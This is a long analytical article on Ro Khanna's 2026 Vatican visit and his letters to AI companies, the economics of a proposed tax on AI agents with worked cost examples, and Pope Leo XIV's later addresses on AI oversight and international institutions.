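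This question would still be more useful for some of the eight companies than for others. Amazon is one of America's largest private employers, so its own figures would be informative. Anthropic and OpenAI have far fewer employees and affect many more jobs through their customers' use of their models. Only a law could make all those customers report, as the bill from Senators Hawley and Warner would. The companies might also refuse to provide their figures, but the public could judge a refusal to give a specific number more easily than two pages about a company's values.

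### No public replies

No reply from any of the eight companies is public. Khanna's press releases up to 24 November don't mention any replies or list which companies had and hadn't responded. McLellan, who wrote about the letters around the time of the deadline, didn't report any replies either. Some companies may have answered privately.

The closest thing to a public response came from Bill Gates, who wrote in an essay published on 26 August that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done". Gates co-founded Microsoft but left its board in 2020, so he couldn't commit the company to anything.

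### Where the agent tax comes from

Andersen, citing Politico, reported on 15 August that Khanna planned to propose a tax on the use of autonomous AI agents, to give companies an incentive to keep human workers. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent might read an invoice, match it to an order, query a wrong price and schedule the payment.

Khanna himself said "Let's have a tax on agentic AI" in the longer video version of his NPR interview, according to the automatic transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ro Khanna*. He pointed out that NPR would have to pay health insurance and payroll tax for a human assistant. In his February op-ed, he proposed a slightly different tax, on tokens, the units of text that AI companies usually bill for. It would cover AI that businesses use to displace labour. Together with a modest wealth tax, it would pay for a "Future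 Workforce Administration" that hires people for public service.

By early December, Khanna had not published a bill that sets out the tax. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the legislation he announced in late September as comprehensive, but gave most prominence to a temporary ban on AI that improves itself. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reported his most recent statement, at a hearing organized by the China committee's Democrats. He said AI would wipe away jobs and worsen inequality unless "Congress regulates and taxes it", but didn't name a rate. The evidence that he plans to introduce a tax specifically on AI agents is therefore still a press report.

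Khanna's remarks to NPR and Andersen's report also suggest different purposes for the tax. Khanna made a fairness argument to NPR, saying that a company should pay similar taxes whether it uses a person or an agent. Andersen describes a tax meant to deter companies from automating. Congress could achieve fairness by copying the payroll tax rate, but deterrence would require a rate that makes an agent more expensive than a worker, which may be much higher.

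### What counts as an agent, and what to tax

A law would have to define exactly what an agent is. If Congress taxed any AI system that takes more than ten steps without a person's approval, sellers would add an approval button after the tenth step, and an office worker would click it repeatedly. If Congress charged a fixed sum per agent, sellers would merge 20 agents into one. An expert interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asked "What counts as one robot?" and thought one token was hard to define, too.

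On 7 August, less than a week before Khanna reached Rome, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to tax the use of AI tokens (Representative Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as H.R. 10044, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, but not Khanna, as the other sponsors. The bill would also create a Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

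Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed taxing technology companies to help workers through an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out that Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. Kilobytes measure the size of data, not how much work a computer does with it. If an AI assistant resized a three-megabyte photo, that could count as 300 units, while a 500-word letter would fit into one.

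Tokens are a better measure because AI companies already count them to bill customers. Congress would then have to choose between a percentage of the price and a fixed charge per token. Suppose an agent uses 500 million tokens a year at $40 per million, which costs $20,000. A charge of $4 per million tokens adds $2,000, the same as a 10 per cent tax. If the price of tokens then falls to $10 per million, the agent costs $5,000. The fixed charge still brings in $2,000, but the 10 per cent tax brings in only $500. A fixed charge therefore protects revenue better when prices fall, though it penalizes a company for choosing a cheap model that needs many tokens over an expensive one that needs few.

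The February version of Khanna's tax would apply only to AI that displaces labour. It would exempt AI that employees use for help, which makes sense because young people's employment has held up better in occupations where people use AI that way. But to apply the rule, a tax inspector would have to know whom the company would have hired without AI. A new company that never had any clerks would not appear to displace anyone, so it could pay no tax, undercut an older competitor that does pay, and put the competitor's clerks out of work.

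### Who pays

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists AI companies and their business customers as the payers of a token tax, and employers as the payers of a robot tax. In an American Prospect op-ed, Casar calls for charging AI providers instead of consumers, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use.

Providers and employers would share the cost of the tax whichever of them Congress charges. If Congress taxes the provider, the provider can raise its prices. If Congress taxes the employer, the provider may have to cut its prices to keep the sale. How much each pays depends on which can more easily walk away from the sale. Collecting from a handful of large providers is simpler than collecting from millions of employers, which is a good practical reason for Casar's choice to tax providers.

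But some agents have no provider to tax, because a company can download an open model and run it on its own computers. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. A tax only on providers would make American services more expensive and leave those models untaxed, and IANS quotes Khanna warning against a world where "Chinese models become the default". To avoid contributing to that outcome, he would have to tax employers' own computing as well, which would require inspections of many server rooms.

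### The clerk and the agent

Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year and an agent that does the same work equally well costs $55,000. Without a tax, the employer saves $5,000 by choosing the agent. A 10 per cent tax adds $5,500, raising the agent's cost to $60,500, so the employer keeps the clerk.

Now suppose the agent costs $20,000. A 10 per cent tax brings it to $22,000, and the clerk still costs almost three times as much. To bring the agent up to $60,000, the tax would have to be 200 per cent. In general, the tax rate that makes the two equally expensive is

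clerk's cost ÷ agent's cost − 1

| Yearly cost of the agent | Tax that brings it up to $60,000 |
|---|---|
| $55,000 | 9% |
| $50,000 | 20% |
| $40,000 | 50% |
| $30,000 | 100% |
| $20,000 | 200% |

The invoice company could automate the work of 40 of its 100 clerks for $900,000 a year, or $22,500 per clerk. A 10 per cent tax would add $90,000 a year and reduce its annual saving from $1.5 million to $1.41 million, so it would still automate. The tax would have to reach 167 per cent before the directors had a financial reason to keep all 40 clerks.

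Even in the close case, the provider of the $55,000 agent could easily undo the tax's effect by cutting its price to just below $54,545, a discount of less than 1 per cent. The agent would then be cheaper than the clerk again after tax. The provider could afford the cut, because providers usually charge much more than a model costs to run. If the price of such agents were halving every year, the clerk's price advantage would disappear within a week anyway.

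Khanna's fairness argument implies a similar rate. American employers and workers each pay 7.65 per cent of most wages in payroll tax. The $55,000 agent would cost about $59,200 at the employer's rate, slightly less than the clerk, and about $63,400 at the combined rate of 15.3 per cent, slightly more. Most economists think workers also bear most of the employer's half through lower wages, so the combined rate is arguably the fairer comparison. But taxing agents at the same rate as people would save very few clerks' jobs if an agent cost a third as much as a clerk.

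Across a whole economy, a small tax can still save some jobs where an agent would be only slightly cheaper than a worker, but only until agents get cheaper. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, each held by someone who costs $60,000, and the cost of an equally good agent is spread evenly between $10,000 and $110,000. Without a tax, agents are cheaper in 500 of the jobs. With a 10 per cent tax, they are cheaper in about 445, so the tax protects around 55 people. If the price of every agent then halves, agents become cheaper in all 1,000 jobs without the tax, and the same tax protects only about nine people.

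### The economics of taxing automation

Keeping a clerk instead of a $55,000 agent costs society $5,000 a year, which is worthwhile if her job matters as much to her as Leo thinks. Keeping her instead of a $20,000 agent costs $40,000 a year. The employer could use that agent, pay her $30,000 a year to retrain, and still save money. So a small tax mostly prevents the automation that brings the smallest gains, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so", while a tax large enough to stop the rest would be quite wasteful.

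In his op-ed, Khanna cites Acemoglu's claim that companies pay about zero tax on digital tools and about 30 per cent when they hire people. The comparison is fair for software that a company buys, because American law usually lets it deduct the whole cost at once. It is weaker for an agent rented by the month, because a company deducts the rent from its profits just as it deducts wages. For rented agents, the bias towards agents comes mainly from payroll taxes and health insurance. Congress could also reduce it by taxing work less. Abolishing the employer's payroll tax would lower the clerk's cost to about $55,700, close to the agent's $55,000, but Social Security would need to replace that money.

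Many economists dislike taxing what businesses use to produce other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the classic argument in 1971. If the government taxes a bakery's oven, the bakery may keep an old one that wastes flour, which leaves the economy poorer. A tax on the bread or the baker's income would let the bakery choose the best oven. In a Brookings article on AI and public finance, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood draw a similar distinction between AI that people consume as a final service and AI that businesses use as productive capital. Korinek advises Anthropic without pay, though the company had no part in the analysis. An agent that processes invoices is productive capital, so Khanna wants to tax the kind of AI for which this objection is strongest.

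The Diamond–Mirrlees argument assumes that the government can compensate the losers well enough by other means. Economists who drop that assumption find some room for a tax. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that the best tax on industrial robots would be between 1 and 3.7 per cent. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found a case for taxing robots only while workers who can't change occupation are still in the labour force. AI may be more disruptive than factory robots, so the right rate could be higher, but this research supports a small or temporary tax, far below 200 per cent.

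ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* reads Leo's encyclical as judging technology by whether it promotes human dignity and fulfilment rather than by productivity. On that view, a country might reasonably choose to be somewhat poorer to keep more people in work. Economists can't show that this choice is wrong, but they can tell Congress how much it costs. For the cheapest agents, it costs most of a salary per job.

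### Objections to a special tax, and its supporters' replies

Some critics think Congress needs no special tax on AI. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts AI will displace so many workers so quickly that the country can't cope, and sees no reason for ordinary income and consumption taxes to stop working. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu proposes shifting towards consumption taxes and reforming both unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training, because he thinks these changes are worth making whatever AI does. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that taxing computing power could slow innovation, reduce productivity gains and make America less competitive.

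Supporters can answer the last point by noting that a $20,000 agent would still be very attractive after a 10 per cent tax, so companies would keep buying agents and developers would keep building them. That reply is sound, but it implies that the tax would not save most of the jobs.

Casar's best argument is that an AI tax would bring in more money as companies use more AI and dismiss more people, which is when the country needs it. The tax would also raise money if employers began dismissing workers before AI companies had made a profit to tax. If companies adopt agents slowly, the tax will raise little and do little harm. But revenue is less closely tied to job losses than he suggests, because a tax on tokens would bring in just as much from a company that gave every clerk an AI assistant and dismissed nobody. In Thomson Reuters' account of the proposals, Jacobs says the bill will tax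 certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". That would help only if the government can tell which uses lead to job cuts.

The goals of raising money and saving jobs also conflict. If a 200 per cent tax on the $20,000 agent persuades the employer to keep the clerk, it raises nothing from that agent. A 10 per cent tax raises $2,000, but the clerk loses her job. She and her employer had been paying about $8,500 a year in payroll tax, so unless she finds other work, the new tax replaces less than a quarter of that lost revenue. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel find a similar confusion in many of the plans, and complain that lawmakers considered which tax to adopt before deciding what they wanted to achieve.

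A brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) separates possible aims that Khanna tends to combine. Congress could use taxes to share economic gains more fairly, to address specific harms done by AI, or to acquire a public stake in the companies that build it. Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund, introduced in June, would give money directly to Americans or use it as Congress decides. Khanna and Casar would spend at least part of the proceeds on jobs such as caring for children and the elderly.

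That use of the money is the part of Khanna's plan closest to the encyclical, since Leo doesn't think financial help alone can make up for lost work. By his standards, a clerk who loses her job to a $20,000 agent and then gets a decent job in a nursery is better off than one who receives a monthly cheque. A 10 per cent tax could pay for some of these jobs, but far from all. It would raise $2,000 from each $20,000 agent, so funding one new job that costs $60,000 would take the tax on 30 agents.

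## What the Pope and Washington did next, August to December 2026

Khanna's office announced his letters on Friday 21 August 2026. That same day, nine days after Khanna's delegation had visited, Leo XIV told members of the International Catholic Legislators Network, politicians from many countries, what he wants from lawmakers. The speech is his clearest statement so far of what he thinks parliaments should do about AI.

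### The address to Catholic legislators

The network dates from 2010. According to *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers* (Arocho Esteves, 2026), it offers Christians in public office religious formation, expert teaching and contact with one another, and its 2026 meeting was about human dignity and AI. Leo XIV had greeted the network a year earlier (*Participants in the Sixteenth Annual Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, 2025). He would very probably have spoken to it in 2026 even if no member of Congress had come to Rome that month.

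In *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) said the legislators' task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that encourage scientific and technical creativity but protect users from exploitation, preserve their privacy, make the use of new technology transparent, and guarantee that the technology strengthens democratic institutions.

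Most of that is ordinary legislative work. Congress could require chatbot companies to tell users what they store about them, and a court could decide whether a company had complied. Strengthening democratic institutions is much harder to write into a statute because, although a law can ban faked recordings of candidates before an election, a judge would struggle to decide whether a search engine had been good for democracy.

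Leo also asked for independent oversight, which he said could work at local, national and international level, and for safeguards so that "no single ideology or interest" dictates the values built into AI systems. In the encyclical he had complained about a few people determining AI's morality, and now he asked lawmakers to act on that complaint. The safeguards would also partly address David Sacks's objection about government power, since they would apply to a ruling party too.

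He then warned that poorer nations may come to rely on richer ones for AI, which could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". If a small country runs its clinics on an American company's model, its health ministry has to accept any changes the company later makes to the price or the model's behaviour. Legislators there could require a second supplier, or require patient records to be kept in a format that another system can read. The warning is more awkward for members of Congress, because the Trump administration has promoted exports of American AI since 2025 partly so that other countries will build on it.

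Leo gave the family more space than any of these other subjects. He worried about content that distorts young people's desires, simulations that replace relationships, and economic models that leave families insecure. He asked for policies that strengthen marriage, support parents in educating their children, and give young people confidence in the future. Politicians in both American parties could comfortably quote much of this, though they would disagree about which policies strengthen marriage.

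He did not mention autonomous weapons or taxes. On work, he said only that subordinating workers' dignity to the optimization of systems is a form of domination. He quoted the encyclical's demand for strong legal frameworks, from paragraph 106, but left its defence of a slower pace for a different audience the following week.

### Bill Gates, public officials and Georgetown

Bill Gates published his essay praising the encyclical on 26 August. National Catholic Reporter grouped him with Khanna and said the encyclical was continuing to gain support among technology leaders and policymakers. Gates's fame makes his support valuable, but he needed little persuading. In 2017 he told Quartz that governments should tax robots that take people's jobs and use the money for work such as caring for the elderly, which is close to what Khanna now proposes. Agreement from the head of a leading AI company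 would mean more, because that person would have to pay for such measures.

Two days later Leo received the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a public administration body whose members have included the Holy See. In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, Leo XIV (2026) called it a serious problem that people are entrusting "decisions concerning human life" to machines. He asked whether people will be able to control these machines in the future, and whether humankind could become "a victim of its own inventions".

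That phrase could refer to choices about who lives and dies, or to any choice that shapes a person's life. The wider meaning is more useful to public administrators, who seldom make life-and-death decisions but often decide who gets a benefit or a permit. In the 2010s, for example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the program raised the scores of parents who were not Dutch nationals. Officials wrongly demanded repayments, often large ones, from tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

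People signed those demands, so a rule that a human must make the final decision wouldn't have protected the parents. They needed officials who would answer for the program, and someone outside the tax authority who could examine and stop it. Leo told the institute that states struggle to regulate the large companies that control AI, and he quoted his line about "a slower pace in adopting AI". A benefits office can follow that advice more easily than an AI developer can, because it has no competitors.

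On 9 September Georgetown University held a public dialogue in Washington about the encyclical. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, the Pope's ambassador to the United States, said that Leo didn't pretend to have answers but had raised questions "that we have to tackle together" (Zimmermann 2026, *AI's future is 'something we have to tackle together'*). This slightly understates what Leo had offered. Less than three weeks earlier he had given the Catholic legislators quite a few answers, though he hadn't proposed specific legislation.

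Anna Rowlands, who had spoken at the encyclical's launch, praised the document for encouraging rational conversation at a time of "magical thinking" about technology solving its own problems. Georgetown's new president, Eduardo Peñalver, said the university had just begun to develop principles for its own use of AI. Some technology leaders were calling for the industry to slow down, and Zimmermann noted that these calls increased in the week after the event.

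### Leo and Trump in late September

Leo returned to AI several times before the end of September. On the 24th, in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said AI might improve the diagnosis of disease, strengthen food and energy systems, and deepen people's understanding of the universe. But he also warned about surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and repeated the encyclical's complaint that AI uses "enormous amounts of energy and water". The next day he spoke in Paris at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. He warned there against separating AI from ethics, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV defiende en la UNESCO la vida desde el vientre materno* (2026). The article's headline was about his defence of life from the womb until death.

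On the flight home from France on 28 September, a journalist asked Leo about catastrophic risks from AI. He said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that he didn't think they were "fake news, as some have said". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) called this an apparent rebuke of Trump, who had talked about such fears at the UN General Assembly the week before. Leo also criticized technology executives who wanted no guardrails.

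Leo said he wasn't in "panic mode" and slept at night, but The News International's *Pope Leo doubles down on AI warnings after return from France* (2026) quotes him adding, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen." In May, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had complained that Leo was avoiding the subject of machines smarter than people. By September, Leo was at least willing to discuss whether people could lose control of such machines, though he left the details to specialists.

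The next day, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. The guests pictured with him included the chief executives of Meta, Google and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, whose companies had all received Khanna's letter. According to Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, Trump said the executives had agreed to voluntary safety standards that would let independent auditors assess the technology, and he compared the agreement to a constitution. He also signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "superintelligence". In an interview that Time published on 1 October, he said, "I'm not going to kill a thing based on phony threats."

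Trump wanted AI and data centres to grow quickly, while Leo wanted governments to take the dangers seriously first. They were closer on auditing, since Trump's agreement included independent auditors and Leo had asked for independent oversight.

They differ over what happens after an auditor finds a problem. If an auditor concludes, days before a model's planned release, that it could help an amateur attack a power station, a voluntary standard leaves the company free to release it anyway. Under the sort of law Leo wants, somebody outside the company could delay the release. Voluntary standards are weakest when a company has the most to lose by following them. They still have some value, because companies can adopt them without waiting for Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for deceiving consumers about its promises.

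Scanlon cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from 1 October in which 31 per cent of American adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, and several Republican candidates had broken with him over expanding data centres. The other 69 per cent did not necessarily agree with Leo, since someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on human dignity and algorithms.

### The address of 30 October

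Four days before the midterm elections, Leo addressed AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organized their meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit known for its 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, among the participants. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes Tegmark's praise for the Vatican's "strong moral leadership". The Vatican, which had shared a stage with Anthropic in May, was now working with people who think companies like Anthropic are moving too fast.

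In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) offered five considerations, several of them familiar from the encyclical. He said that AI's future depends on human choices, so people may refuse some uses of it, and that its benefits must reach those who need them most. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. That standard would be hard for a new model to meet, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

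He also objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He repeated his claim in paragraph 99 that these systems feel nothing, but his practical argument doesn't depend on it. If an AI agent were a legal person and cheated a pensioner, its maker could tell her to sue the agent, which might own nothing. Companies are legal persons too, but they have assets, directors and usually insurance. People who think AI might suffer could support laws to protect it without making it liable for anything, just as the law forbids cruelty to dogs without making them legal persons.

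Leo went further than the encyclical's rule about lethal and irreversible decisions. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". In the English version, his examples were a person on a "target list" and one in a border control database. The Italian version has a list of suspects instead of a target list, which suggests police work rather than killing. Both versions extend the rule to some decisions that officials can reverse. Khanna had included individual freedom in his letter to Meta, but nothing suggests that Leo took the idea from him.

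Finally, Leo said that people already know many of the right principles and now need institutions that can put them into practice, particularly effective international ones. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) put this point in its headline, but Leo was slightly more cautious. The official Italian text calls this challenge "forse quella più urgente" (perhaps the most urgent).

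For example, he encouraged the states meeting in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The main forum there is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which the Holy See belongs. Its members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. When the convention failed to produce a full ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada and other countries wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons could also end up without the countries that matter most.

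### What an international institution would have to do

Leo described the institution's tasks in general terms. It would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm. The difficulty is clearest when a person's case crosses borders.

Suppose a nurse from Ghana flies abroad for a new job, and the border software there flags her as a risk. A company in a third country wrote the software, using a model that an American lab trained. The officer turns her away, and she loses the job. The border agency says the software is confidential, the company says it only advises, and the lab has never heard of her. A court in any one of these countries may be unable to get records from the others.

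An institution that could help her would need standards for testing such software and recording what it does, and inspectors with a right to see those records, including at the lab. It would also need an office that accepts complaints from ordinary people, and enough authority to make the agency correct her entry and pay her for the lost job. Without that authority, the institution might give her only a sympathetic report.

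UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It covers fairness, privacy and human oversight but isn't binding, and the Trump administration's withdrawal from the agency takes effect at the end of December 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, sets technical standards and runs the AI for Good summit, but it can't inspect AI labs either. In July, Leo sent the summit a message about how the encyclical had grown out of listening to many people who work with AI, according to Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026).

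The UN also has a panel of 40 scientists, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess AI's risks and opportunities. The idea came from the advisory body whose members included Paolo Benanti, the friar who almost certainly met Khanna's delegation. That body also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but in 2024 it advised against creating one yet, while Leo seems to want one sooner.

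The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, comes closer. It opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. Governments that ratify it must provide accessible remedies when AI violates human rights, although the treaty exempts national security and gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with companies. The Council's European Court of Human Rights already hears complaints from individuals and can order governments to pay them. If the border were in Europe, the nurse might win there, though it could take years.

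The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report violators to the UN Security Council, but China and the United States both have a veto there, so a similar arrangement for AI would work badly against the two countries where most leading developers are based. The European Union's AI Office has more direct power because it can demand information from the makers of large models and fine them, but only for models offered in the EU.

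No existing body therefore does the whole job, and a single new one might not be the best answer. Under Leo's principle of subsidiarity, an international institution should take on only what countries can't do themselves, such as inspecting the largest data centres or getting records across a border. The risk of censorship that Sacks fears is also greater at the global level, because governments that jail their critics would help write the rules. An institution with power over weapons tests and stolen opportunities would be much safer than one with power over what a chatbot may say about Tiananmen Square.

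### Congress after the visit

By early December, no bill, hearing or amendment was publicly known to cite the encyclical or the Vatican trip as its basis. One may still exist, since members of Congress introduce thousands of bills. But Khanna had good reason to publicize any such connection, as he did with his letters to the eight companies.

Those letters, which no company has publicly answered, are the one measure that clearly came out of the visit.

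Most of the relevant bills were already under way before the visit. Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and Hawley and Warner's bill on reporting jobs lost to AI also predates the encyclical. Bernie Sanders's AI wealth fund, Khanna's data centre resolution and Greg Casar's token tax all came before the delegation reached Rome. Khanna's own tax proposal dates back to February, so the trip can't have given him the idea, though it may have encouraged him to press for it.

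Leo's influence on the temporary ban on self-improving AI is harder to judge, because Khanna announced the ban in late September, after the visit. Leo doesn't ask for such a ban in the encyclical. The Nobel laureates who met at Castel Gandolfo in July took the encyclical as their starting point and called for something similar, so Leo may have influenced the ban indirectly. But Khanna justified it by the risk of extinction, which AI researchers had been warning about for years, and the calls from inside the industry to slow down are at least as likely an explanation.

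The Pope's greatest influence on Congress is probably on what members feel able to say, which is also the hardest effect to measure. Elham Tabassi had doubted that the encyclical would drive legislation but thought it might change the conversation, and nothing that happened in Congress by December contradicted her.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. As the senior Democrat on the House China committee, Khanna is the obvious candidate to chair it. But it is a select committee, which expires with the Congress that created it, so the House has to vote to renew it, and the new Speaker will choose its chair.

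As chair, Khanna could set the committee's agenda, call hearings and issue subpoenas. In August he could only ask eight chief executives to describe how their policies fit the Pope's principles, but from January he might be able to make some of them testify under oath or hand over documents.

The subjects would have to fit the committee's purpose, which is competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a witness who had refused to answer a committee's questions, because the committee hadn't made clear how the questions related to its inquiry. Khanna could reasonably demand records from Nvidia about chip sales, or from Anthropic and OpenAI about Chinese companies copying their models. He would have a much weaker claim to Amazon's figures on how many young clerks it hires. The House could broaden the committee's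 purpose when renewing it, but permanent committees already cover labour and banking, and their chairs would be reluctant to share those subjects.

The committee still couldn't send a bill to the House floor. A tax on AI agents would have to go through the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes. Special budget rules sometimes let the Senate pass a tax by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Trump, who talks of "phony threats", is unlikely to sign a tax designed to slow automation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

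Even with a Democratic majority, the proposals most likely to pass are those that some Republicans already support, such as protecting children online or making employers report jobs lost to AI. Requiring a human decision before a weapon kills someone might be another, since JD Vance endorsed the principle in May. Congress could add that requirement to the annual defence bill, which it passes nearly every year and which presidents are reluctant to veto.

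Khanna will also need a new partner for any bipartisan work that results from the trip. Dan Newhouse, the Republican who led the delegation with him, didn't run for re-election and leaves the House in January.
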